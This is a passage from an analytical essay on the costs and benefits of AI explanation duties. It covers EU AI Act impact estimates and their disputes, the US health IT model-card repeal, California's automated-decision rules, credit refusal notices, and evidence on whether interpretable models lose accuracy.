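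The Board didn't list the missing figures among its main objections, though it did ask the Commission to say what success would look like and how to measure it. The table doesn't give even a rough count of the people affected. For explanations, it might have included estimates of how many people high-risk systems turn down each year and how many of them get no reason, which would have shown how many people a cost of €3,627 per system was supposed to help.

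### The €400,000 small business

In July 2021 the Center for Data Innovation (CDI), part of the American think tank ITIF, published far higher estimates. Mueller's *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years* added that a small business with a turnover of €10 million would pay up to €400,000 for one high-risk product, about 40% of its profits.

The €31 billion can be reconstructed from an earlier calculation by CEPS and its partners of what the five requirements would cost if they applied to every AI system in the EU and no company already met any of them. On their higher forecast of investment, the costs for 2021 to 2025 add up to €31.3 billion.

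CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU’s AI Act* (2021) objected to both conditions because the main requirements apply only to high-risk systems, which the researchers had assumed to be 10% of all AI systems, and because companies already do some of the work. With both corrections, the study's own five-year total is €2.4 billion. Most of the difference comes from restricting the estimate to high-risk systems.

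Mueller told Tech Monitor that the 10% was arbitrary and that the sectors on the high-risk list made up as much as 35% of the European economy. A Commission official replied that not every use of AI in those sectors would be high-risk. In education, for example, the Act covers software that grades students or decides who gets a place, but not software that draws up the timetable. Mueller was right that the 10% was a guess, and the researchers had admitted that nobody knew the true share. But even 35% would reduce the €31.3 billion to €11 billion, before any allowance for work companies already do, so the headline figure was wrong even on CDI's own view of the Act's scope.

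CDI had a better case on the €400,000 figure. CEPS suggested that CDI had "probably simply added" two of the study's figures, €330,000 for setting up a quality management system (documented procedures for designing, testing and monitoring products) and getting one product approved, and €71,400 for a year's upkeep. But that sum is in the support study, which gives a range of €264,400 to €401,450 for a company of 100 people that starts without a quality management system.

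CDI mistakenly applied the figure to a smaller company. For a company with 50 employees, the study estimates €216,000 to €319,000. These numbers are also less reliable than they look, because they come largely from one health software expert at Philips, who based them on the rules for medical devices. Six of the 11 people who answered a survey at the researchers' workshop thought they were the most realistic estimates.

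The official told Tech Monitor that most such companies already had quality management systems and so would face no additional costs. The study doesn't support that either. It puts the cost for a 50-person company that only has to upgrade its system at €159,000 to €202,000. This includes a €62,400 salary for someone to oversee the system, which the researchers elsewhere treat as a cost that companies of this kind would have anyway. Without that salary, the range is about €97,000 to €140,000.

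Much of the confusion arose because the two sides used different documents. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), Commission staff said they had left quality management systems out of the impact assessment because most AI companies already had them, and including the cost would be "misleading". Haataja and Bryson (2021), in *What costs should we expect from the EU’s AI Act?*, pointed out that the Commission had dropped some of the study's cost categories, so readers had to treat the study and the impact assessment as separate sources. CDI cited the impact assessment for numbers that appeared only in the study.

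Very little of the €400,000 has to do with explanation. At the top of the range, setting up the quality management system costs €160,100 and documenting the product costs €30,000. Outside auditors cost €114,150, although the Commission's proposal let most providers of the systems listed in Annex III, including credit-scoring systems, check their own compliance. Most of the total cost falls in the first year. If €400,000 is 40% of the company's profits, the €71,400 that recurs is about 7% of them.

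One of Mueller's arguments didn't depend on which figures were correct. If companies already ensure that their systems are robust and accurate, as the Commission claimed, he thought this undermined the need for a law. The official replied that safety and fundamental rights couldn't be left to companies' goodwill. Both points can be true. But if a third of providers would explain their systems anyway, an estimate of the rule's effects should exclude the benefits of those explanations as well as their costs. The Commission applied a business-as-usual factor only to costs because it hadn't priced the benefits, so its low cost figure looks better than it should. The providers who wouldn't explain voluntarily may be the ones whose systems most need explaining, in which case the remaining benefits would be relatively large.

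CDI's analysis was one-sided too, because its estimates include no benefits. ITIF notes that it also excludes costs nobody could quantify, such as entrepreneurs leaving Europe. The €31 billion figure still appears in the headline of The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, which cites sources from 2025.

### Savings from the 2025 Omnibus

When the Commission proposed to amend the AI Act in November 2025, it calculated what companies and authorities would save. The staff paper that the European Commission published with the proposal gives these annual figures:

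| Change | Calculation | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| Simpler documentation for small mid-caps (companies slightly too big to count as small or medium-sized) | 25% × €8,000 × 1,250 companies | €2.5m |
| Later start for the high-risk rules | 34% × €200–600m | €68–204m |
| No duty on companies to ensure staff understand AI | €1,000 × 222,750 companies | €222.75m |
| No registration of systems exempt from the high-risk rules | €100 × 1,485 companies | €0.15m |
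| Supervision of some systems by the EU's AI Office | 62 fewer officials × €60,000 | €3.7m |
| Total | | €297–433m |

These are savings from the original proposal, which legislators changed before adopting it. For example, they set fixed dates for the high-risk rules instead of tying them to the completion of technical standards.

Only the documentation row changes what a provider has to write about its system, and it accounts for less than 1% of the total. The €8,000 is the sum of the 2021 estimates for documentation (€4,390) and information (€3,627), so the table of minutes, including its queries, was still in use four years later.

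In 2021 the Commission reduced its estimate of these costs by a third because companies would do some of the work anyway. In 2025 it calculated the savings from the full amount, so it put a higher cost on the same paperwork when proposing to relax the requirement. Whether the figure was annual or one-off also changed. CEPS and its partners called their total an annual cost, the 2021 draft listed the reduced figure as a one-off cost per system, and the 2025 paper counts the saving every year.

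The estimate of 1,250 companies also looks wrong. The staff started with 38,000 small mid-caps and assumed that 41% use AI, that a third of those develop it, and that 10% of the developers have high-risk systems. That gives about 520 companies. Leaving out the 41% gives a number close to the published one. With 520 companies and the 2021 discount, the annual saving would be about €0.7 million instead of €2.5 million. The staff also assumed the 25% reduction in paperwork, which they call conservative but don't derive from any data.

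The estimate for the later start errs in the other direction. It relies on a survey of companies that had signed the AI Pact, a voluntary scheme for preparing for the Act. The Commission asked them how much costs would rise if the rules applied before the technical standards were ready. A fifth expected an increase of more than 80%, 13% expected 50–80%, and 27% expected 20–50%. The other 40% gave no figure. The average is 34% only if those 40% are counted as expecting no increase. Among those who answered, it would be about 57%, which would raise the saving to between €113 million and €340 million. But the percentages could come from as few as 15 companies, and the saving can't be a permanent annual gain because a delay saves this money only until the standards arrive.

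The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital Omnibus is heading in the wrong direction* (2026) raises a more basic objection, that the Commission described its work as a cost-benefit analysis but counted only savings. Under the Commission's own guidelines, officials should also consider indirect costs and lost benefits, so that savings don't undermine a rule's purpose. In the paper's best example, dropping registration would save each company €100, but authorities would have to find out for themselves which providers had declared their systems exempt, and the public would lose a way to check. Companies that had already prepared for the original dates might also have to pay to adapt again.

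The European Commission's staff acknowledged that the later start could delay the Act's protection of fundamental rights, but judged this proportionate because applying the rules without standards might be extremely costly or practically impossible. They estimated the cost of applying the rules early but didn't quantify the harm from applying them late. A rough estimate of that harm would have been possible. If the rules would have prevented 1,000 wrongful refusals a year (an invented number), a 16-month delay would mean about 1,300 more people wrongly refused. Even without a monetary value, such an estimate would have given legislators something to weigh against the €68 million to €204 million.

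### Repealing a duty to explain rankings

The other half of the Omnibus, still under negotiation, would repeal most of an explanation duty that has applied since July 2020. The Platform-to-Business Regulation requires online marketplaces, booking sites and search engines to disclose the main factors they use to rank the businesses they list. A hotel can find out, for example, whether paying more commission would move it up a booking site's results.

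The Commission does not estimate in euros what the repeal would save. It argues that newer laws impose most of the same requirements. The Digital Services Act requires platforms to disclose the main parameters of their recommender systems, and the Digital Markets Act requires the largest platforms to rank businesses fairly. The more these laws overlap with the repealed rules, the less the repeal saves. If a platform spends €50,000 a year on explaining its rankings and would still have to spend €45,000 of that under the newer laws, the repeal saves it €5,000 a year.

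Some businesses would lose an explanation where the overlap is incomplete. For instance, the duty in the Digital Services Act doesn't apply to small platforms. The Commission recognises some gaps, including in the protection of self-employed platform workers, and would keep certain provisions until 2032.

Its main evidence that the old law achieved little is a 2023 review, which found that many platforms weren't complying, many businesses didn't know their rights, and hardly anyone had complained. An estimate that assumed full compliance would have overstated both the law's costs and its benefits, and the same could happen with Article 86. But the lack of complaints is hard to interpret, because hotels may have had no use for the explanations or may never have learned that they could ask for them. A survey of what platforms spent on ranking explanations, and of whether the businesses they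 list ever used them, would have helped settle the question.

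## What explanations cost in American rulemaking

American health officials, unlike the Commission, estimated how much repealing an explanation duty would save. The duty comes from a federal rule known as HTI-1, which sets standards for the electronic record software that doctors and hospitals use. Certification under these standards is voluntary for developers, but hospitals rely on it to take part in some Medicare programmes.

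Since January 2025, HTI-1 has required certified software that comes with a predictive tool, such as one that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, to give users 31 facts about the tool. According to Nonalgorithmic's blog post *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), these include who built and funded the tool, which patients it suits, its known risks, the data it learned from and how well it performs. Officials call the set a "model card". Developers must also manage the risks of their tools. The card doesn't explain why the software flagged a particular patient, so HTI-1 imposes a documentation duty, like Article 13 of the AI Act.

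### The price of a model card

In December 2025 ASTP/ONC, the office that runs the certification programme, proposed a rule, known as HTI-5, that would remove the model cards. The proposal, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2025), repeats the hours that officials had estimated for HTI-1. Building everything the decision-support standard required would take 2,200 to 4,600 hours per product. Keeping the model cards up to date would take 0 to 1,085 hours a year, and risk management 0 to 285, depending on how many tools the developer supplies.

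The office values an hour of developer time at $139, the average software developer's wage of $69.50 doubled to cover benefits and overheads. At that rate, building the functions cost $305,800 to $639,400 per product, or $71 million to $148 million for the 232 products with this certification. Some of that money paid for functions other than explanation, such as letting users switch decision tools on.

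HTI-5 would save only the yearly upkeep, because developers have already spent the rest:

| Yearly work that HTI-5 would end | Hours per product | Cost for 232 products |
|---|---|---|
| Maintaining the certified functions | 211–442 | $6.8m–14.3m |
| Updating the model cards | 0–1,085 | $0–35.0m |
| Risk management | 0–285 | $0–9.2m |
| Total | 211–1,812 | $6.8m–58.4m |

The highest total is almost nine times the lowest, mostly because ASTP/ONC didn't know how many predictive tools each developer supplies. Counting the tools in those 232 products would have narrowed the range considerably. For the maintenance figures, the office assumed that upkeep costs 12% of the original development work each year and that HTI-5 would end 80% of that upkeep. It acknowledged that it knew of no published evidence for similar percentages elsewhere in the analysis.

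News reports mostly quoted a much larger number, $1.53 billion, which was the office's estimate of the savings from the whole proposal over all future years. Most of the proposal concerned other requirements, such as how software records family medical history or encrypts passwords. At the midpoint of each range, the decision-support changes account for $32.6 million of the $166.9 million in yearly savings, or about a fifth.

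### What happened to the $3 billion benefit

Officials estimated the benefits of HTI-1 in dollars, which the Commission didn't do for the AI Act. They reasoned that if hospitals could see how well each tool performed, they would choose more accurate ones, which would catch more cases of sepsis. They estimated that this would save up to $3 billion over ten years. They also put a dollar value on a second example, hospital admissions that good outpatient care could have prevented.

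The HTI-5 analysis doesn't count any of this as a loss. The only cost it includes is $284,132 for 644 people to spend four hours each reading the rule. The office argued that the benefits of HTI-1 "are not being realized". It had found no public evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had opened a model card, and no research showing that the cards had helped hospitals choose better tools.

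The office had good reason to doubt the $3 billion because it depended on several untested steps. But the office was writing less than a year after the duty began, and it didn't report having surveyed hospitals or examined usage logs. Its evidence that clinicians lack the time and training to use model cards came from developers, who pay for the cards. If nobody has studied whether hospitals use them, we can infer very little from the lack of evidence.

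The office could have calculated how large the benefit had to be to cover the cards' upkeep. A saving of $3 billion over ten years is roughly $300 million a year. The cards would need to achieve about a fifth of that saving at the highest estimate of annual upkeep, $58.4 million, and only about 2% at the lowest. An analyst might still have concluded that the cards achieve less, but would have had to explain why.

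The estimated savings also depend on how developers respond. The office didn't expect its proposals to change what the software does, because developers had already built these functions and customers wanted them. If developers voluntarily keep their model cards up to date, they save little and hospitals lose little. Developers get the full savings only if they stop, and hospitals then lose any useful information the cards provided.

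Nonalgorithmic argues that they weren't, because their main readers are the hospital committees that buy and monitor software, and notes that most public comments on the subject opposed removing them. Commenters aren't a representative sample, so this doesn't show how many hospitals use the cards. Committees can still ask for the same facts in their contracts, but that may take developers more time. If 100 hospitals each send a developer their own questions and each set takes 15 hours to answer, the developer spends 1,500 hours, more than the highest estimate for updating a public card.

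The office finalised HTI-5 in October 2026, having scaled back its plans (Landi, 2026, *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements*). It had proposed to remove 34 certification standards. The final rule removed 14 (Vaidya, 2026, *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*), and the model cards were among the requirements removed (Pennic, 2026, *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*). Although the final rule removes far fewer standards than proposed, the estimated savings rose slightly, from $1.53 billion to $1.55 billion.

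ONC's final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), presents the removals as giving developers more time for their customers' needs. The rule takes effect on 28 December 2026, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a review by GAO, Congress's audit office. Until then, developers still have to provide the cards.

### California's automated decision rules

California requires a Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment for its most expensive regulations. In 2024, economists prepared one for a package of privacy rules. Some of the rules applied to businesses that use automated technology to make significant decisions, such as those about credit, housing, education or jobs. These businesses would have to tell people about the technology before using it on them and let them opt out. People could also ask how it had contributed to a decision about them.

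Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, an article for the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market think tank, quotes the assessment's figures:

| Part of the package | First year | Each later year |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity audits | $2.0bn | $308m–615m |
| Automated decisions | $835m | $125m–250m |
| Updates to existing privacy rules | $369m | None estimated |
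| Risk assessments | $207m | $31m–62m |

The package would therefore cost about $3.4 billion in its first year, but three-quarters of that would pay for requirements other than explaining decisions. A risk assessment may describe how a system works, but the business writes it for itself and the state, not for the applicant it refused.

The $835 million figure is based on an estimate that programmers at each business would need 240 to 360 hours to make the changes. At $91.14 an hour, that costs $21,874 to $32,810, with a midpoint of $27,342. The state's main privacy law covers 52,326 businesses, but nobody knew how many of them used automated technology for significant decisions. The economists averaged three possible shares, 25%, 50% and 100%, to get about 58%, or 30,524 businesses. Multiplying that by $27,342 gives $835 million.

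The economists asked people in the industry how long the risk assessments would take and settled on 120 hours. For automated decisions, they relied on their own understanding of how the rules differed from existing law. If they had used the federal health office's $139 an hour, the estimate would have been about 50% higher.

Even the $835 million covers more than explanations, because it combines notices, opt-outs and answers to requests without giving a figure for each. It also counts only programmers' hours, leaving out the time a lawyer needs to write the notice and an employee needs to answer someone who asks about a decision. When an applicant opts out, somebody also has to decide the case by hand, which could easily cost more than explaining an automated decision.

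The economists assumed that annual costs in later years would be 15–30% of the first-year cost, regardless of how many people a business makes decisions about. A landlord with 20 applicants and a bank with two million would both spend around $4,100 to $8,200 a year. The assessment estimated the dollar value of the cybercrime losses that the package would prevent, but it described the benefits of the automated decision rules, such as fairer treatment, only in words.

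### Fewer businesses at the same price

In 2025 the California Privacy Protection Agency narrowed its rules on automated decisions. The draft had covered technology that was a key factor in a human's decision, along with some profiling for advertising. The final version covers technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. CalMatters, a Californian news organisation, reported in May 2025 that the agency had reduced its estimate of the rules' first-year cost from $834 million to $143 million.

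The new figure is almost exactly what 10% of the 52,326 businesses would pay at the original $27,342 each. So the agency seems to have lowered the total cost only by cutting the share of businesses that had to comply from 58% to 10%, leaving the cost for each one unchanged.

This reduces the benefits too. If a lender's staff read each applicant's file and can overrule the score, the lender may not have to explain the score, even though it may still be the reason most people are refused. The $691 million cut therefore measures only the reduction in costs. To measure the lost benefits, the agency would have needed to estimate how many people would no longer be entitled to an explanation.

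California approved the final rules in September 2025. Businesses that already use the technology must comply by 1 January 2027, the day Colorado's law is due to take effect. From then on, Californians who ask will be entitled to learn about the technology's logic and how the business used the output to reach a decision about them.

### The AEI's recalculation

Rinehart, writing before the agency narrowed the rules, thought the official estimate was too low. He objected to averaging the three scenarios because, in his view, the estimate for a rule that may apply to every business should assume that it does. He also pointed out that many small businesses would have to hire contractors, who charge far more than an employee's hourly wage. He found front-end engineers charging $395 an hour, more than four times the official rate.

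These are fair points about the upper end of the range, although a rule limited to significant decisions was unlikely to affect all 52,326 businesses. Rinehart's arithmetic is a bigger problem. He calculates from the state's figures that the automated decision rules would cost $18 billion to $28 billion over ten years, discounted at 2% a year. But $835 million in the first year, followed by nine years at $125 million to $250 million, comes to only $1.9 billion to $2.9 billion at that discount rate. His other ten-year totals also appear to be about ten times too high. His preferred estimate, which assumes that every business complies and uses official wages, is $31 billion to $49 billion but should be about $3.2 billion to $4.9 billion.

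Applying the same method to the narrower final rules gives $0.3 billion to $0.5 billion over ten years. Quoting the $18 billion to $28 billion figure today overstates the official cost by a factor of nearly 60.

Rinehart also asked three chatbots to act as compliance officers and estimate the hours a business would need in its first year. Claude's estimate was 450 to 640, Grok's 480 to 730 and ChatGPT's 80 to 300, compared with the official 240 to 360. He concluded that the chatbots consistently predicted higher costs than officials did, which suggested that officials underestimate them. The chatbots' predictions were higher for later years, for which the official estimate was 36 to 108 hours and ChatGPT's was 40 to 150, but most of ChatGPT's first-year range was below the official one.

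It isn't clear that a chatbot's estimate is evidence of what compliance would cost. None of the three chatbots had records of what businesses spend on it. A chatbot told to act as a compliance officer may list every task the job could involve, including work the business already does. Agreement between chatbots adds little evidence, because they were trained on much of the same text. Rinehart himself calls all these estimates "heroic". He could test the method by asking chatbots to estimate the hours required by an older rule, then comparing their answers with the hours businesses have since recorded.

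Official estimates can be wrong. Rinehart cites a 2018 review in which Congress's audit office examined 200 federal paperwork estimates. One was too low by as much as $270 million, and another was too high by more than 12 million hours. Errors in both directions suggest that officials are often guessing, which is a different problem from the consistent underestimation he suspects.

In *The Hidden Price Tag of California's AI Oversight Bill*, Rinehart (2025) examines AB 1018, a bill that would regulate automated decisions much more broadly. He quotes the state's fiscal analysis, which found that the bill might cost state agencies hundreds of millions of dollars a year. The University of California's health system alone expected to spend $42 million at first and about $24 million a year after that. The state's water board warned that the bill's definition could cover Excel workbooks.

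The analysis of AB 1018 doesn't give a separate cost for explanations either. The bill would require clear disclosures, but also impact assessments, appeals, human alternatives and, from 2030, outside audits. Fiscal analyses also count only government spending. Rinehart again used chatbots to estimate the cost to private firms, and their ten-year estimates ranged from $620,000 to $8.3 million per firm. He acknowledges that his totals for the whole economy, which reach the trillions, are certainly too high. The legislature did not pass the bill in 2025.

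### Half a minute per credit refusal

Regulation B, which requires lenders to give refused applicants the main reasons, is much older than these rules, and its official cost is tiny. American agencies must estimate the time their paperwork requirements take. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the regulation against many lenders that aren't banks, has for years assumed that about 530,000 businesses each spend 45 minutes a year setting up and checking their refusal notices. It adds 15 seconds for each notice and assumes about 200 notices per business.

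That is 95 minutes per business, or just under half a minute per notice, and about 840,000 hours a year in total. At the $42.67 an hour that California used for compliance officers, each notice costs 34 cents and all of them together cost about $36 million a year. At the health office's $139 an hour, each notice costs $1.10. Postage may cost more than the explanation if the lender mails the notice.

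When Congress created the duty, it expected that lenders who had to give reasons would discriminate less, and that applicants would learn how to improve their chances and find out when a lender had acted on wrong information. Paperwork estimates like this one don't put a dollar value on these benefits, so they can't show whether the notices are worth 34 cents.

A lender that already knows the reasons, like the bank with the points table, could plausibly fill in a notice in fifteen seconds. A lender with a complex model first has to work out the reasons, and the estimate includes almost no time for that.

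The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau made this gap more important. In a 2022 circular, it told lenders that they couldn't excuse a vague notice by saying that their algorithm was too complex to understand. If they used post hoc explanations, they had to be able to check their accuracy, which the bureau warned might be impossible for some models. In a second circular, in 2023, it added that lenders couldn't just tick the nearest reason on the bureau's sample form. If a lender reduced someone's credit because of what they had bought and where, "purchasing history" might be too vague.

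Suppose a lender spends 500 hours a year checking its explanations, at $139 an hour, for a total of $69,500. If it refuses 100,000 people a year, the checking adds about 70 cents to each notice, which triples the official cost, compared with about $35 if it refuses 2,000. The lender might then switch to a simpler model, and the paperwork estimate doesn't include any accuracy lost by switching.

The bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025 as part of a broader retreat from regulating by guidance, and it is uncertain how much weight regulators would now give its views on algorithms. But the circulars only interpreted existing law. The duty to give specific and accurate reasons comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which make no exception for complex models. A lender that can't identify its reasons therefore still risks breaking the law.

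### Three methods for one lender

Officials in the three cases measured different things, so their totals can't be compared directly. But their methods can be applied to the same lender. Suppose it uses one model and must explain every refusal. The table shows what each method would give as the cost per refusal, using the wage from each case (and California's compliance wage for the credit notices):

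| Method | Lender that refuses 200 people a year | Lender that refuses 100,000 people a year |
|---|---|---|
| Health software: yearly upkeep of one product | $147–1,259 | $0.29–2.52 |
| California: first-year programming | $109–164 | $0.22–0.33 |
| Credit notices: yearly setup plus time per notice | $0.34 | $0.18 |

The highest estimate is 14 times the lowest for the large lender and about 3,700 times the lowest for the small one. The health and Californian methods treat explanation as a fixed cost, while the credit method assumes nearly all the work is done before anyone writes a notice.

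The task that takes the most hours therefore differs between the estimates. In the health estimate, updating the model cards takes up to 60% of the hours. California's estimate covers only programming. For credit notices, slightly more than half the time is spent on the notices themselves and the rest on setting them up. A lender with a complex model would have to do all three kinds of work: documenting the model, writing software that extracts the reasons, and sending the notices.

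None of the three estimates includes the time people spend reading explanations. For model cards this could be substantial, because a hospital committee that spent ten hours on each of 20 tools would use 200 hours a year. The estimates also leave out the cost of handling disputes from people who have read an explanation. If 5% of the people who receive a 34-cent notice complain, and each complaint takes a loan officer an hour at $42.67, complaints add $2.13 per notice, about six times the cost of the notice itself. Some of those complaints will correct mistakes, so a rule that looked cheap because nobody complained would probably be achieving very little.

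## Whether explainable systems perform worse

None of these estimates counts the extra bad loans and mistaken refusals that follow if a rule pushes lenders towards simpler, less accurate models.

In the invented country, suppose lenders decide 400,000 applications a year, including the 100,000 they refuse, and each mistake costs €2,000. If every lender's model became one percentage point less accurate, the cost would be

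400,000 × 0.01 × €2,000 = €8 million a year.

Explanations that gave the main reasons and the bank's figures had a net benefit of €0.5 million. A fall in accuracy of about 0.06 percentage points, or 250 extra mistakes, would cancel that benefit.

Most lenders could probably keep the models they have. If those that switch handle a tenth of applications and lose one percentage point of accuracy, the cost is €0.8 million, which is still more than the net benefit. The cost would rise to €2 million if the 400 extra mistakes were all bad loans that lost €5,000 each.

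An analyst would therefore like to know the loss of accuracy to within a fraction of a percentage point. The evidence is much less precise, and researchers disagree about whether there is any loss.

### Rudin's argument that nothing need be lost

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, at least as a general rule. Her claim is strongest for structured data whose variables have a clear meaning, such as income or missed payments. In her work on many problems in health care, criminal justice, energy and finance, she had not yet found a high-stakes problem that needed an opaque model.

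Her explanation is that a dataset often allows many models that are about equally accurate but work differently. Researchers call these models the Rashomon set, after a Japanese film in which four people give different accounts of the same murder. If *f*\* is the best model and *L* measures error, the set contains every model *f* for which

*L*(*f*) ≤ *L*(*f*\*) + *ε*

where *ε* is the extra error someone is willing to accept. If the best credit model is wrong about 27% of borrowers and the lender would accept 27.5%, *ε* is half a percentage point. When a great many models meet that standard, at least one of them is probably simple enough to read.

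Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024) make the argument more exact in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* by assuming that every complex model has a simple one that makes nearly the same predictions. A shallow decision tree, for example, can often approximate a deep one. If so, a larger and more varied Rashomon set (the set of models that perform about equally well) must contain more of these simple models. Noise tends to make the set larger. A credit file doesn't show who will lose their job next year, so a model that fits every detail of past loans is partly fitting chance events, which doesn't help it with new applicants.

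This makes it likely that a good simple model exists, but someone still has to find it. Rudin accepts that the search can be computationally hard and that many organisations lack the experts to do it. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared sixteen interpretable methods on 216 datasets and found that those designed to produce very compact models took significantly longer to train. So even if a duty to explain doesn't reduce accuracy, it may require more computing time and more spending on salaries.

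One of Rudin's examples is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, but a model with only three rules had a similar error rate on data from Broward County, Florida. The model predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and anyone with more than three earlier offences. It may even do better in practice, because staff have fewer entries to mistype. If they mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake.

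COMPAS is weak evidence about complex machine learning, though. Rudin notes that experts designed it by hand and that it would probably be interpretable if its owner published it.

Her work on New York's electricity grid is a better test. The algorithms her team tried differed by at most 1% in performance on the same data. Being able to read the models helped the team find and fix errors in the data, which improved the predictions significantly. Comparing models on the same finished dataset would miss this benefit.

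### Evidence from credit and public policy

In 2018 FICO, the American credit-scoring company, ran a contest in which entrants had to build an opaque model of loan defaults and then explain it. Rudin and colleagues later compared several kinds of model on the contest data:

| Model | Accuracy on test data |
|---|---|
| Two-layer additive model (interpretable) | 73.8% |
| Logistic regression | 73.1% |
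| Boosted trees | 72.3% |
| Eight-layer neural network | 72.2% |
| Random forest | 69.7% |

An additive model scores each factor separately and adds up the scores, much like the bank's points table. Boosted trees and random forests combine many decision trees, usually too many for anyone to follow. The results varied by about two points between test samples, so the exact ranking means little, but the opaque models showed no advantage.

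The contest data had only 23 variables, all summaries of a person's credit history. Specialists had already done much of the work that a complex model might otherwise do. When Blattner and colleagues used 518 variables, limiting the lender to a simple model with five of them raised prediction error by 18% to 22%. Five is a severe limit, and an additive model with 50 variables might have lost much less accuracy. But the FICO result doesn't hold for every set of credit data or every definition of "simple".

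Bell and colleagues (2022) questioned that definition. Using education and housing data, they tested how well people understood different models, for example by asking them to predict a model's output. They found no direct trade-off between accuracy and explainability, partly because people sometimes understood the opaque models as well as the supposedly interpretable ones. If that is generally true, a law that bans complex models could reduce accuracy without helping anyone understand the decisions.

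Another way to avoid losing accuracy is to keep the complex model and explain it with a separate tool. In 2022, FinRegLab, an American research organisation, and Stanford researchers tested such tools on credit models. Some tools were reasonably good at identifying the factors behind a refusal, but quality varied and none was best at everything. A lender would lose no accuracy if its tool correctly explained what its model does.

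### Newer models for tables

These comparisons predate tabular foundation models, which developers train on huge numbers of mostly artificial tables. Given a table of past cases and their outcomes, such a model predicts the outcomes of new cases without further training.

Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *TabAbax*, report results for 99 methods on TabArena, a benchmark of 51 real datasets. The strongest interpretable method there with wide use is the explainable boosting machine (EBM), an additive model that draws a curve for each factor and sometimes adds effects for pairs of factors. The table shows how far each model falls short of the best method on each dataset, as an average percentage of the model's own error:

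| Model | 38 datasets with categories to predict | 13 datasets with numbers to predict |
|---|---|---|
| LimiX-2 (foundation model) | 4.1% | 1.0% |
| TabPFN-3 (foundation model) | 14.0% | 4.9% |
| XGBoost (boosted trees, tuned) | 20.5% | 11.3% |
| EBM (interpretable, tuned) | 22.7% | 16.9% |
| Linear model (interpretable, tuned) | 33.1% | 38.8% |

For yes-or-no predictions, the benchmark counts an error when a model ranks two cases in the wrong order, such as scoring a borrower who defaulted as safer than one who repaid. For every 100 such errors the EBM makes, XGBoost makes roughly 97 and LimiX-2 roughly 81. Rudin's claim therefore still looks about right for boosted trees, the opaque models she mostly had in mind, but wrong for the best models of 2026.

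The accuracy gap also changes quickly. In May, *TabPFN-3* (2026) reported a shortfall of 8.7% for that model on the 38 datasets. By the end of October, the shortfall was 14.0% because competitors had improved. If an impact analysis measures the gap only once, when legislators propose a duty to explain, the gap may be much larger by the time the duty applies.

A ministry would rather have the gap in points of accuracy, because ranking errors don't convert directly into wrong decisions. According to *TabTune* (2025), foundation models typically beat boosted trees by 2 to 4 points. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) found a similar gap on 49 datasets, where the foundation model TabPFN scored 0.854 and XGBoost 0.828. The uncertainty range for the difference was 0.010 to 0.047.

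If an EBM is about as accurate as boosted trees, a lender that must use one gives up perhaps 2 to 4 points. In the invented country, that would cost €1.6 million to €3.2 million a year if it affected a tenth of applications. But tabular foundation models don't always beat boosted trees. In *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026), TabPFN-3 beat XGBoost on small sets of diabetes and heart patients but lost on two collections of intensive-care records, where XGBoost scored 0.819 and 0.792 and TabPFN-3 scored 0.792 and 0.759. A large lender would have to test the models on its own loans.

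It may also be possible to make the new models easier to inspect. In *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026) changed the last layer of such a model so that each prediction is a weighted average of past outcomes. The modified model performed as well as existing foundation models on 55 datasets. A loan officer could see that a refusal depended mostly on, say, twelve earlier borrowers, nine of whom had defaulted. She still couldn't see why the model treated those twelve as similar to the applicant, so this explains less than the bank's points table does.

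### A Danish estimate in money

Nielsen, Raaschou-Pedersen and colleagues (2024), in *Trading off performance and human oversight in algorithmic policy*, calculated the benefit of a more accurate model. Denmark had decided to cut university places by 10%. They asked what would happen if each programme used a model to predict students' chances of graduating and turned away the 10% with the lowest chances.

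One study measured how often different methods ranked a student who graduated above one who dropped out. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. School grade averages, adjusted for the programme, were right 64.6% of the time. Logistic regression, an interpretable model, reached 68.5% using more detailed information about grades. A transformer, the kind of neural network behind modern chatbots, reached 69.6%.

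Using logistic regression instead of the current rankings would bring the government an estimated $86 million more a year, mostly in taxes on higher earnings and spending. The transformer would add a further 136 graduates and $31 million a year. An interpretability requirement would therefore keep about three-quarters of the total financial gain. The $31 million lost each year would be roughly a thousand times the €29,277 that CEPS and its partners estimated it would cost to meet five of the AI Act's requirements.

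The $31 million estimate depends on an uncertain gap of only 1.1 points and assumes that the extra graduates benefit as much from their degrees as others do. But it would have to be hundreds of times too high for the paperwork to be the larger cost.

### Images, text and general-purpose models

The Rashomon argument is weaker for photographs and language. It works best when outcomes are noisy, as with loan defaults. A clear photograph of a bird contains most of the information needed to identify its species, so a detailed model can be much more accurate than a crude one. A short list of important pixels would also mean little to anyone.

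Rudin describes a partial solution for images, a network that compares parts of a photograph with examples it has learned. It might classify a bird as a clay-coloured sparrow because the head and throat look like those of sparrows in its training data. These networks were about as accurate as the opaque networks they were based on. But identifying birds is a narrow task, and birds have distinct parts that people can point to.

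No interpretable model can do what a general-purpose language model does, such as summarising a claimant's letters, answering questions about them and drafting a reply. If the law required every system in a benefits office to be interpretable, the office would have to stop using general-purpose language models. If one of these models saved staff ten minutes on each of 50,000 cases a year, and staff time cost €32 an hour, the ban would cost about €267,000 a year in staff time. A full estimate would also add the harm from any mistakes the model would have prevented and subtract the harm from any it would have caused.

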